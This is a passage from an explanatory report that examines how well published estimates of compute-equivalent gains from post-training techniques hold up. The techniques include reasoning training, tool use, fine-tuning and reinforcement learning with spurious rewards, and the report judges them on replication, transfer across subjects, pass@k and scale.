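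- On character-level tasks such as recognising palindromes, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that thinking mode could lower the score of one Qwen model and made almost no difference to a Gemma model.
- When models judged other models' answers, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that 16.6% of the reasoning cases came out right only with thinking and 1.7% only without it. In ordinary chat, both modes were right 93.4% of the time.

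The broad pattern from 2024 still partly holds. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 subject areas in which thinking brings little or no benefit, and lists arithmetic, geometry, algorithms, formal logic and strategic games among the tasks that do benefit.

### Do reinforcement-learning gains reach other subjects?

Developers usually test models trained with reinforcement learning on the subject they were trained in. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 18 such models, and the models they were trained from, on the same 16 benchmarks. Four benchmarks cover mathematics, seven cover programming, and five cover medicine, law, finance and checking facts against tables.

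The study started with 466 models on the sharing site Hugging Face and kept those with public training data and a suitable starting model, then added a few related ones. Every model had at least ten "likes" from users, so the sample may favour models with impressive published results. But the models' developers had no say in choosing the tests.

| | Subjects in the training data | Other subjects |
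|---|---|---|
| Average change (points) | +2.9 | −3.2 |
| Median change | +1.7 | −2.5 |
| Largest gain | +30.1 | +24.3 |
| Models that improved | 10 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

Someone who saw only the best result would expect a gain of 30 points, while the typical model gained less than 2 even in its own subject. The results also agree with the retests described earlier. DeepScaleR gained 5.4 points in mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere, while Open-RS3 gained nothing in mathematics or elsewhere.

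The average loss of 3.2 points in other subjects is less reliable than it looks because it depends on three models that lost between 23 and 28 points each. The other 15 gained 1.3 points on average. One of the three, the finance model Fino1, scored 3.3% on PubMedQA before training and 1.3% after, although guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%. Scores that low probably reflect unreadable answers rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

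The largest gains, of 30 and 25 points, also look suspicious. They came from two versions of Absolute Zero Reasoner, both trained from coding models that had not learned to follow instructions. One version also gained 24 points outside its own subject. Learning to answer in the expected form could explain much of such a broad improvement.

#### Training on one subject at a time

Many of the 18 models had been trained on a mixture of subjects, which makes it hard to tell which subject caused which effect. Hu and colleagues therefore trained three models themselves from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill, using the same settings for each. They trained one on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 programming problems, and one on 40,000 questions in other fields.

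None of the three models improved significantly overall outside its own subject. The mathematics model gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. A different training algorithm gave almost the same result. But when Hu and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, mathematics training added 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, so training on one subject doesn't always lower scores in others.

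The boundary also depends on how similar the subjects are. The mathematics model also improved at programming, but got worse on questions about medicine, law and similar fields. Oddly, the model trained on those fields got better at mathematics and worse on tests in those fields. "In-domain" and "out-of-domain" are therefore rough labels, and a technique's CEG in one subject can indicate its CEG in closely related ones.

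### What a fixed set of tests can and can't fix

Davidson and colleagues recommend that future experiments measure CEGs on benchmarks specified in advance. Sprague and colleagues and Hu and colleagues used fixed sets of tests for every model, whether or not it did well on them, which partly meets this recommendation. Neither study reports CEGs, so their results can't replace any of the survey's figures.

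With a fixed set of benchmarks, researchers still have to choose how to weight them. Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of questions times its number of runs, so GSM8K makes up nearly half of their mathematics average, although they include it as one of the easier tests. With equal weights, the harder competition problems would count for more, and the average gain could be quite different.

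### When a narrow gain is the one that matters

A gain on only a few tasks is still useful to someone who cares about those tasks. A company that wants software to do arithmetic should use the result for arithmetic, even if the calculator doesn't help with translation. The same is true of dangerous abilities. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent built from several copies of GPT-4 that could search the web, plan a chemical synthesis and send instructions to a laboratory robot. They add that developers could train verifiers to check instructions for biological experiments, as others have done for mathematics. An evaluator worried about chemical weapons would learn little from an average that included law exams and palindromes.

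This is a good reason to reject discounts like SaferAI's "average task" when the concern is one specific ability. It doesn't justify using the highest published CEG instead, because a multiplier of 1,700 on competition mathematics is not evidence about chemistry. The evaluator needs a result from tasks that resemble the threat. If no model can do those tasks without the enhancement, as with operating a robot, the CEG has no meaning, and the evaluator should report the success rate with the enhancement instead.

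The multiplier must be an average over many kinds of task when it represents general progress. Forecasters need such an average when they add enhancements to growth in training compute, and so do developers deciding whether to spend money on more pre-training or on better tools for a general assistant. A regulator may need both an average and results for a specific ability. A compute threshold for all large models requires an average, because compute is used there as a proxy for general capability. To limit one dangerous ability, the regulator needs tests of that ability with the best enhancements available.

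## Have other groups and other models shown the same gains?

A result on well-chosen tasks can still depend on the one model the developers used. Other researchers can test the result in three ways. They can rerun the method on the same model to expose lucky runs and faulty tests. They can try the same idea on a different model to see whether the gain comes from the technique or from something peculiar to the first model. Or they can apply the method to a smaller or larger model to see whether the gain changes with scale.

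An exact rerun can come close to the published score. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, followed a published recipe for training a small reasoning model to imitate a better one. The trained model averaged 69.5% on three mathematics tests, compared with the 69.8% reported by the recipe's developers. But when Kapoor and colleagues reran the LATS scaffold, it scored several points lower than reported.

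Most of the survey's figures are not backed by any repetition. Davidson and colleagues used one paper for each technique and calculated the CEG at the scale that paper used. Only chain of thought has a second estimate from other models, and that estimate is far lower than the first.

### Mathematical fine-tuning on another model

Nobody outside Google could rerun Minerva, because Google released neither the model nor its training data. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Llemma*, tried the same idea on an open model. They started from Code Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with extra training on 500 billion tokens of code. They trained it further on a 55-billion-token collection of scientific papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 200 billion tokens, which took several passes over the collection, and the 34-billion-parameter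 model on 50 billion.

For the MATH problems, they used Minerva's own four-example prompt and scored answers similarly. The table compares the gains in percentage points. The last column is a new CEG, which uses the difference between the two sizes of plain Code Llama as the slope and assumes that both were trained on the same amount of text.

| Benchmark | Minerva, 8 billion | Llemma, 7 billion | Llemma, 34 billion | Survey's fitted CEG for Minerva | CEG from Llemma, 7 billion |
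|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.6 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 1,700 | 16 |
| OCWCourses | 6.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 67 | 7 |
| GSM8K | 12.1 | 25.9 | 21.9 | 5 | 9 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | 13.6 | 12.6 | 8.5 | 5 | 4 |

On MATH, the two groups got almost the same gain from different models and different data. Yet the CEG is 1,700 for PaLM and only 16 for Code Llama, because plain Code Llama improves with size much faster on MATH than PaLM did. On the two easier benchmarks, the CEGs are similar in both families, which is some reassurance that a figure between 4 and 9 is meaningful for those benchmarks.

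The new CEGs are rough because each comes from a line through only two models, and the estimate of 16 requires extending that line to a plain model about three times the size of the larger Code Llama. The simpler lower-bound method doesn't need a line. Llemma with 7 billion parameters outscored plain Code Llama with 34 billion on every benchmark in the table except MMLU, though its lead on OCWCourses was less than a point. This gives a lower bound of about 5 on those benchmarks. Code Llama's two sizes are too close together to test the survey's bound of 67.

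Azerbayev and colleagues also made a small test from 32 mathematics questions in the May 2023 SAT, an American college entrance exam. The models can't have seen these questions, because their training data ended in April. The 34-billion-parameter model went from 13 correct answers to 23. Even on such a small test, that gain is hard to attribute to luck or leaked questions. The smaller model's rise from 9% to 53% is less informative. Guessing would give about 25%, and plain Code Llama scored below that largely because it often failed to finish with a valid answer.

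The gains from majority voting also replicated. Voting added 15.5 points to the smaller Llemma's score on MATH and 11.3 to the smallest Minerva's, and it also helped Llemma more than Minerva on the other three benchmarks. Azerbayev and colleagues didn't have the compute to try voting on plain Code Llama, so we can't tell how much it would have helped without the fine-tuning.

### Tools against stronger baselines

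Toolformer learned to use its tools through fine-tuning. Showing a model a few examples of tool use in its prompt takes less compute, and many papers report gains from doing so. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, suspected that these papers had compared their methods with weak baselines on too few models. They ran 342 experiments with four models, from Flan-UL2 (20 billion parameters) to Flan-PaLM (540 billion), on two tests of factual reasoning (StrategyQA and MuSiQue) and two that involve arithmetic (GSM8K and DROP).

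They compared five ways to use a tool. In the one closest to Toolformer, the model writes a tool call in the middle of its answer, and the program inserts the result before the model continues. In the second, the model breaks the question into smaller ones and searches for each. In the third, it searches after every reasoning step. In the other two, the model answers first and then uses a tool to check and correct the answer. Every method had the same search engine or calculator.

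The researchers designed their baselines more carefully than usual. Besides ordinary chain of thought, they tested models on the tool methods' prompts with the tools switched off, so the model had to write the tool's output itself. They also wrote new examples for all the prompts, since models may have memorised the published ones, and tried three prompts of different lengths for each combination.

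A baseline without tools scored highest in 10 of the 16 pairings of model and test. A baseline scored highest for all four models on both StrategyQA and DROP, while a tool method scored highest for three of the four on both GSM8K and MuSiQue. Three of the five tool methods work only with a search engine, so they were run only on the two factual tests. Tool methods outnumbered baselines on those tests, so choosing the single best score should, if anything, have favoured the tools there. The tools also made prompts 5 to 10 times longer and answers 2 to 5 times longer.

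The models called the tools in at least 70% of cases, but often incorrectly. Jacovi and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from the tool methods. On the arithmetic tests, about 80% of the errors began with a wrong input to the calculator, and the other 20% came from a bad inference after a correct call. On the factual tests, the search engine caused only about 10% of the errors.

Jacovi and colleagues tested prompting, not training, so this result doesn't overturn Toolformer. It may help explain why the Toolformer developers trained their model, since a model that has practised calling a calculator should give it better inputs. But it shows that access to a tool helps little by itself, and that a gain on one model can disappear on another.

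#### A model that could use its tool

The Llemma experiments suggest the opposite. Azerbayev and colleagues let Code Llama write and run Python programs, and this helped it a lot. The model had no special training in tool use, only a few examples in the prompt, but it had already been trained on a great deal of code.

| Model and test | Plain | With Python | With mathematical fine-tuning | With both |
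|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, MATH | 4.5 | 17.2 | 18.0 | 21.5 |
| 34 billion, MATH | 12.2 | 23.5 | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 10.5 | 27.1 | 36.4 | 40.1 |
| 34 billion, GSM8K | 29.6 | 52.7 | 51.5 | 62.6 |

So the direction of Toolformer's gain in mathematics reappears on another model. The size is harder to compare, because Python can do far more than a calculator. On GSM8K, Python has a CEG of about 4 for the smaller model, calculated from the same slope as before. The survey's figure for Toolformer in mathematics is over 20, but it comes from comparing GPT-J with GPT-3, which belong to separate model families.

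The table also includes measurements of two enhancements both separately and together, which Davidson and colleagues wanted but rarely found. On MATH, the smaller model's CEG is about 14 with Python and 16 with fine-tuning. If the gains multiplied, the combined CEG would be about 220, but the measured figure is about 33. On GSM8K, the product is 34 and the measured figure is about 12. Fine-tuning and Python evidently fix many of the same mistakes.

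### Verifiers, rated steps and teachers

The evidence for trained verifiers is thinner. The figure of 26 comes from GPT-3 models on GSM8K, and only from the largest training set, which had 7,500 problems. OpenAI researchers used verifiers again when they studied process feedback, this time with stronger models on MATH. That suggests confidence in the idea, but the later work compared one kind of verifier with another, so it didn't measure again how much a verifier adds to a model that has none. It doesn't confirm the size of either gain, the 26 for verification or the 8 for process feedback.

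AlphaCode's figure has at least held up when the amount of sampling changed. The survey's comparison used 1,000 candidate programs per problem, and the smaller model with the enhancements also beat the larger one without them at 10,000, 100,000 and a million, though all of these results come from the same models and the same developers.

Self-generated data has a little more support. In a separate experiment from the paper behind the survey's figure of 22, researchers trained a small model on programs written by a larger one. The small model's score rose from 7.5% to 38.2% when they kept only programs that passed the check, and to 21.5% when they kept everything. Huang and others (2022) clearly improved a model's question answering by training it on its own most frequent answers, with no automatic check, so the gains are not limited to programming. Neither experiment measured a CEG that can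 be compared with the 22.

Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, learned from answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and this approach has spread widely. OpenThinker and R1-Distill both improved greatly by imitating a stronger reasoning model, and their gains held up in standardised retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Imitation may teach only what the examples cover, an objection for which Davidson and colleagues cite *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by Gudibande and colleagues (2023), but Davidson and colleagues thought that Orca looked "remarkably general". No one can really reproduce Orca's CEG of 10, because it depends on a guess about how much compute OpenAI spent on ChatGPT. A new student with a different teacher would yield a new number, determined largely by how good the teacher is.

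### Random rewards that worked on one family

The clearest warning about relying on one model comes from reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math on mathematics problems with less and less informative rewards. They first rewarded correct answers, then answers that matched the model's own majority answer, then any answer in a box, then answers known to be wrong, and finally answers chosen at random.

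The 7-billion-parameter model gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 from correct rewards, 24.1 from wrong ones and 21.4 from the coin toss. These gains are measured from the low baseline that Chandak and colleagues criticised. The model ended up about equally good whether the coin toss gave each answer a 0.1%, 30% or 70% chance of a reward, though it learned at different speeds. It stayed the same only when no answer ever received a reward.

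The team then repeated the training on eight more models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the coin toss, which gave mixed results. Four Llama models and two versions of OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed flat or got worse unless the rewards were informative. With few exceptions, two methods that other groups had published based on Qwen results also improved only the Qwen models. One method trains a model on a single problem, and the other rewards the model for matching its own majority answer on the test questions.

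Models from the same family behaved alike, and larger ones gained more from random rewards. Shao and colleagues suspect that larger models retain more knowledge from pre-training for these rewards to bring out. Models already trained with reinforcement learning gained very little from nearly any reward.

#### What was being brought out

Part of the explanation seems to be that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more.

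This can't be the whole explanation. The figures above average out to the model's starting score of 49.4%. If training had made the model write code every time and changed nothing else, its score would have risen to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, or about half the gain from the coin toss. The gain could be even smaller if the model already tended to use code on the problems where code works best.

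The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, the training algorithm's limit on how far one update can change the probability of each token. The limit acts unevenly and can strengthen whatever the model was already likely to do, even when the reward is noise. *Checking the Checkers* presents this alongside two rival explanations. The first is leaked test questions, which *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops by proposing that such training makes Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The second is that strong models in general respond this way, since the clipping effect looks too small to explain the gain and some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipped training on random rewards mostly changes how varied the model's output is.

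Later work also makes the differences between families seem less sharp. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes coin-toss training on OLMo-2 with strings of random tokens as the "problems". Results differed sharply depending on whether the instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string, as they did in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Two versions of OLMo-2 also changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers with identical rewards. The response seems to depend on the state of the particular model and on the prompt, with the family name as a rough guide to both.

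### When the surprising results hold

The rule that Wu and colleagues proposed in *Mirage or Method?* is that odd training methods work only on tasks the model can already solve within several attempts. They measure this by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that is right in 2 of 16 attempts has a pass@8 of about 77%, so it may look weak on a single try and still count as able to do the task.

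They trained Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The table shows three of their eleven tests. SynLogic is a set of logic puzzles, and Operation is part of the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench.

| Test and model | Untrained | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
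| SynLogic, Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 |
| SynLogic, Llama 3.1 | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Operation, Qwen2.5 | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Operation, Llama 3.1 | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |

The gains from correct rewards reproduce, appearing in both models on all three tests and on the other eight. Random rewards helped both models on Operation, which both could often solve within several attempts, but hurt Llama on mathematics. Neither model could complete the text of a single Operation question, so leaked questions are an unlikely cause of the gains there. This is good evidence that random rewards can work without contamination, but it doesn't show whether contamination played a role on MATH-500, where Qwen had memorized many of the questions.

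The rule fits less neatly than Wu and colleagues suggest. Random rewards added 8.7 points for Qwen on SynLogic, a test they class as one that it couldn't do. They also compared a Qwen model straight from pre-training with a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions, so some of the difference may come from that extra stage. (Shao and colleagues tested Llama in both forms and saw little benefit from random rewards in either.)

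Baselines are a problem here too. Wu and colleagues measured untrained Qwen2.5 at 40.8% on MATH-500, without examples in the prompt, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 64.6%. Compared with the higher score, training on correct rewards added about 6 points instead of 30, and 6 points is almost exactly what Llama gained. The model trained on random rewards scored lower than the untrained one. The two groups used different settings, so these differences are only approximate, but they suggest that much of Qwen's apparent improvement came from an initial test that understated its ability.

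A model trained with random rewards can serve as a control. If random rewards repair the format of a model's answers as well as correct ones do, the gap in scores between the two trained models measures what the correct rewards taught. On MATH-500 that gap is 13.5 points for Qwen and 11.8 for Llama, much closer than their raw gains of 30 and 6 points. The gaps differ more on the other two tests. On SynLogic they are 32 points for Qwen and 21 for Llama, and on Operation, where Llama had less room to improve, they are 29 and 7.

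Training on a single problem did worse. Qwen reached between 58.7% and 65.2% on MATH-500, depending on the problem, while Llama started at 32.5% and ended between 30.3% and 33.1%. An elaborate procedure for choosing the best problem did little better than picking one at random.

### Do separate runs fix the same problems?

An average gain of 5 points could come from every run of a technique fixing the same problems, or from each run fixing a different handful. Only in the first case does the result reflect something stable about the technique and the model. Duan examined this using eighteen trained models, most of them made by other groups. Eight started from R1-Distill and ten from Qwen2.5-Math, both with 1.5 billion parameters. The study focused on problems that the starting model solved less than about 10% of the time, and sampled 64 answers per problem from each trained model.

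To measure agreement, Duan split the runs from one starting model into two halves, averaged each half's gain on every problem, and calculated the correlation r between the halves. Averaging over all the runs is more reliable than averaging over half of them, and a standard formula adjusts for this:

R = 2r / (1 + r)

The square root of R is the "noise ceiling", the highest correlation with the average gain that any prediction made in advance could be expected to reach. A ceiling of 0.9 means the halves correlate at about 0.68.

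The ceiling among independent runs was 0.89 for R1-Distill and 0.90 for Qwen2.5-Math. The ceiling was just as high on problems from competitions held in 2025 and 2026, so leaked older questions don't explain it. But when Duan compared the two starting models on 152 problems that both could sometimes solve, their average gains correlated at only 0.25. Which problems improve depends mostly on the starting model, even though both models belong to the Qwen line. The correlation might be even lower between models from unrelated families.

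A single run can be unreliable even when the ceiling is high. The effect shared by all runs explained only 28% of the variation in one run's gains on R1-Distill, and 36% on Qwen2.5-Math. Sampling noise explained another 5 to 7%, and the rest was specific to the run. Open-RS3's gains matched those of the other runs least closely. Its reported gain of 18 points shrank to 1 in the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues. DeepScaleR, which did well in that retest, matched the other runs much more closely.

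On many problems, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math model failed to finish with a boxed answer, and training fixed this. Duan left those problems out of the main analysis. Including them raises the shared effect from 36% to 87% of the variation, so the runs agree most strongly on the improvement that has the least to do with mathematics.

These correlations describe the pattern of gains across problems, not their average size, so two starting models could gain the same number of points on entirely different problems. But the pattern matters more than the average to anyone who wants to know whether an enhancement will unlock a particular ability in a new model.

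### Gains that grow or shrink with scale

The survey's figures come from models of very different sizes. Those for retrieval, self-generated data and AlphaCode's techniques come from models with 125 to 300 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues reasonably decline to extrapolate any CEG to a larger scale.

Google trained Minerva in several sizes, so its results show why. The table combines the Minerva scores that Azerbayev and colleagues quote with the PaLM scores that Lewkowycz and colleagues report. The last two columns show how much fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones).

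| Benchmark | Gain, 8 billion | Gain, 540 billion | Odds multiplied by, 8 billion | Odds multiplied by, 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.6 | 24.8 | 10.8 | 5.2 |
| OCWCourses | 6.2 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| GSM8K | 12.1 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | 13.6 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

In points, the gain doubled on MATH and nearly vanished on GSM8K, so the same fine-tuning seems to help large models more on one test and less on another. But the gain shrank on all four tests when measured in odds, which are probably the better guide here because scores follow an S-shaped curve. On MATH, the large PaLM had just reached the steep part of that curve, where any improvement adds more points. Part of the decline may also reflect less training, since Google gave the 62-billion-parameter Minerva only two-thirds as much extra text as the smallest one.

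On a straight line between the smallest and largest PaLM models, fine-tuning has a CEG on GSM8K of about 2.6 for the smallest and 1.2 for the largest. Applying the survey's GSM8K figure of 5 to the largest PaLM would therefore overstate the CEG by a factor of about four.

Other techniques help more once a model is capable. Small models gained little from solved examples in the prompt, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn when to call a tool. Measuring these techniques on a small model therefore underestimates their gains on larger ones. Chain-of-thought prompting helped large models more than small ones in 2022, but by 2025 it added almost nothing to models with reasoning training, which write out their steps anyway.

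A tool that makes up for a weakness helps less as the weakness goes away, but one that requires skill can help more as the skill improves. In the experiments by Jacovi and colleagues, a calculator clearly helped Flan-UL2, the smallest model, while on GSM8K the largest model was the only one that did best without a tool. Larger models make fewer arithmetic errors, so a calculator has less to correct. But Python added 17 points to the GSM8K score of the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama and 23 to that of the 34-billion-parameter version, presumably because the larger model writes better programs.

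Orca's method needs a teacher model better than the student, so it can bring small models closer to the best ones but can't improve the best model, as Davidson and colleagues point out. Its CEG must shrink as the student approaches the teacher. It therefore belongs in an estimate of how far an ordinary developer can catch up, but not in an estimate of how far the leading models will advance.

The most careful measurements of scale dependence concern pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues could see that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale only because they had a curve for each method. Most of the survey's source papers report results for two or three sizes of the plain model and often only one size of the enhanced model, so they can't show whether the gain grows, shrinks or stays the same as models get larger.

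## Are the estimates for reasoning models better founded?

Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate of the gain from reasoning training drew on a larger number of plain models than most of the survey's source papers did. In reasoning training, developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a long chain of thought before it answers.

### How Epoch AI arrived at a factor of ten

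Epoch AI fitted a sigmoid curve to the GPQA diamond scores of OpenAI's plain models and used it to estimate a CEG of about 9 for o1-high (o1 at its highest reasoning setting) over GPT-4o. It repeated the calculation for o1-preview, o1-medium and o3-high, and for two sets of competition mathematics problems, OTIS Mock AIME and the hardest level of MATH.

It also compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking". For both companies, the CEGs were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

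Epoch AI used the two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking. Each contributed roughly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so if the total CEG is 10, each contributed a factor of √10, or about 3.

### The same threats again

The pairings of reasoning models with baseline models are guesses. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, in which case GPT-4o is the wrong baseline and the estimated gain includes any other improvements OpenAI made between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgrade may have included better data as well as reasoning training, so the factor of 3 for training could include the effects of both.

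Epoch AI also had few models to fit a curve to. It had too few data points for Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, and no compute estimates for Google's Gemini. The two families it did use had opposite results on the mathematics tests, with a higher CEG on Mock AIME than on MATH for OpenAI's models and a lower one for Anthropic's. Even for a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens for thinking, the CEG was four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA diamond.

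With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens as the baseline, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It writes 2 to 3 times as many even without extended thinking, which multiplies its output by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI didn't give the older model similar inference compute, for example by sampling 20 to 60 answers and taking a vote, so we can't tell how much of the gain it could have achieved with the same compute. Larger thinking budgets also tended to give larger CEGs, so the multiplier depends on the budget.

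Epoch AI acknowledges that the scores could be contaminated, but doesn't estimate the effect, which could go in either direction.

One error probably makes the estimate too low. Newer GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, but the curve treats the whole improvement as an effect of compute. If 5 of the 15 points that separate the plain models in the invented example came from better methods, compute alone adds 10, and the CEG rises from 6.3 to 10^(12/10), or about 16.

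Because there are errors in both directions, the range of 1 to 100 is more informative than the single figure of 9. Epoch AI calls the estimates "highly uncertain" but considers them fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks. That seems right if the improvement includes the effect of the extra thinking. The evidence for a large gain from the training alone is much weaker.

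### What it does better than the survey

The scores come from Epoch AI's own collection of benchmark results, so the estimate depends less on papers written to introduce a technique. The baselines were finished chat models, already trained to answer questions, so they are less likely to be affected by the faults that lowered the baselines in several reinforcement-learning papers. Epoch AI also reports the spread across models and benchmarks, whereas the survey usually kept the highest value.

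It then went beyond science and mathematics, comparing the average scores of reasoning and plain models on every benchmark in its collection that had suitable pairs. Only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others showed a gain of more than 5 points. The exceptions included GeoBench, where a model guesses the location of a photograph, and a test of creative writing.

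These are gains in points, and Epoch AI didn't convert them into CEGs. But on AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers, o1 scored higher than GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI probably trained with more compute. If OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 reasonably well, this direct comparison shows that the CEG was above 1 without the need for a curve, as with the survey's lower bounds.

The breadth of the gains is probably the estimate's most important advantage over the survey's narrower results. However, gains on 90% of benchmarks don't imply equally broad gains on real work, because most benchmarks consist of closed questions with answers that are easy to check, and reasoning training works best on those.

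Little independent work exists to compare it with. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) lists only three estimates for post-training: the 2023 survey, Anthropic's unexplained figure of threefold a year, and the estimate of 10 for reasoning models. More recent experiments on open models don't report CEGs, but they do test the exact model that training started from.

### One attempt or hundreds

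Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) also measured pass@k, the chance of success within k attempts, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion.

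The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained models overtook them on every benchmark after tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of problems from the Minerva paper, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but lowered the score with 256 attempts.

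A hypothetical test with two problems shows how both can happen. The untrained model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Training raises the chance to 80% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The average score with one attempt rises from 5% to 40%. With 128 attempts, the untrained model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

Lucky guesses could have helped the untrained models, since a model that tries hundreds of times may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. They also tested the untrained models without solved examples in the prompt, which should have disadvantaged them, especially with few attempts.

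The CEG of reinforcement learning therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows. It is above 1 with one attempt, but below 1 with enough attempts for the model without this training to score higher. The one-attempt figure is the relevant one for a user who wants a single answer and can't check it. Someone who can test hundreds of answers automatically, as a programmer often can, could get much of the benefit without the training.

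By contrast, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill, which was trained to imitate a stronger model, did better than the Qwen2.5-Math model it came from, however many attempts the two were given. This fits the standardised retests, in which gains from imitation held up best.

#### Replies to the result

The best-known counterexample is ProRL, which continued reinforcement learning for much longer on a wider range of tasks. According to Strozzi's *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), ProRL reported that scores rose at every number of attempts and that the trained model solved some problems the base model never did. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that training can go beyond the base model.

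Strozzi's own experiment supports Yue and colleagues. Strozzi trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own solutions to small programming tasks, after an exact check removed the wrong ones. In all four training runs, the trained model did better than the original with 8 attempts but worse with 64. The survey's CEG of 22 for self-generated data comes from a similar method, so it may also depend on how many attempts the test allowed. But four runs of one small model on artificial tasks are limited evidence.

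### Varying pre-training and reinforcement learning together

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest to running a controlled CEG experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained small language models on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They tested 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning compute.

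Reinforcement learning improved the score throughout when models had one attempt per puzzle. The larger models' score with 16 attempts stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell, though more pre-training could still raise it. If Shen and colleagues had calculated a CEG for the larger models, it would have been clearly above 1 with one attempt and close to 1 with 16.

Models pre-trained on more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. So did a 1-billion-parameter language model when it was pre-trained on more mathematical text, though that test covered only one-attempt scores. A CEG measured on a model with little pre-training could therefore be too low for a model with more.

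Shen and colleagues also found that, on easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The finding partly reconciles the two sides, because the model may occasionally have made those correct moves before training. A move with a 4% chance would turn up at least once in 64 attempts 93% of the time.

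Their fitted formula puts the best share of compute for reinforcement learning at about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. Epoch AI assumed that reasoning training added less than 20% to the compute of early reasoning models. If developers devote larger shares to it, reasoning training will no longer be a small addition to pre-training, and a CEG that leaves out the compute it uses will be misleading.

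### Finishing, reliability and reach

A test also limits how many tokens a model may write. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they came from, all of which already reasoned at length. Each model answered every problem eight times under several token limits. Yang divided the change in the one-attempt score into three parts:

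- **Finishing** is the change from completing more or fewer answers before the tokens run out.
- **Reliability** is the change from being right more or less often in completed answers.
- **Reach** is the trained model's score on problems that its starting model completed and got wrong all eight times, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong in the same way.

Outside the problems that count towards reach, the calculation is

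finishing = (f₁ − f₀) × r₁

reliability = f₀ × (r₁ − r₀)

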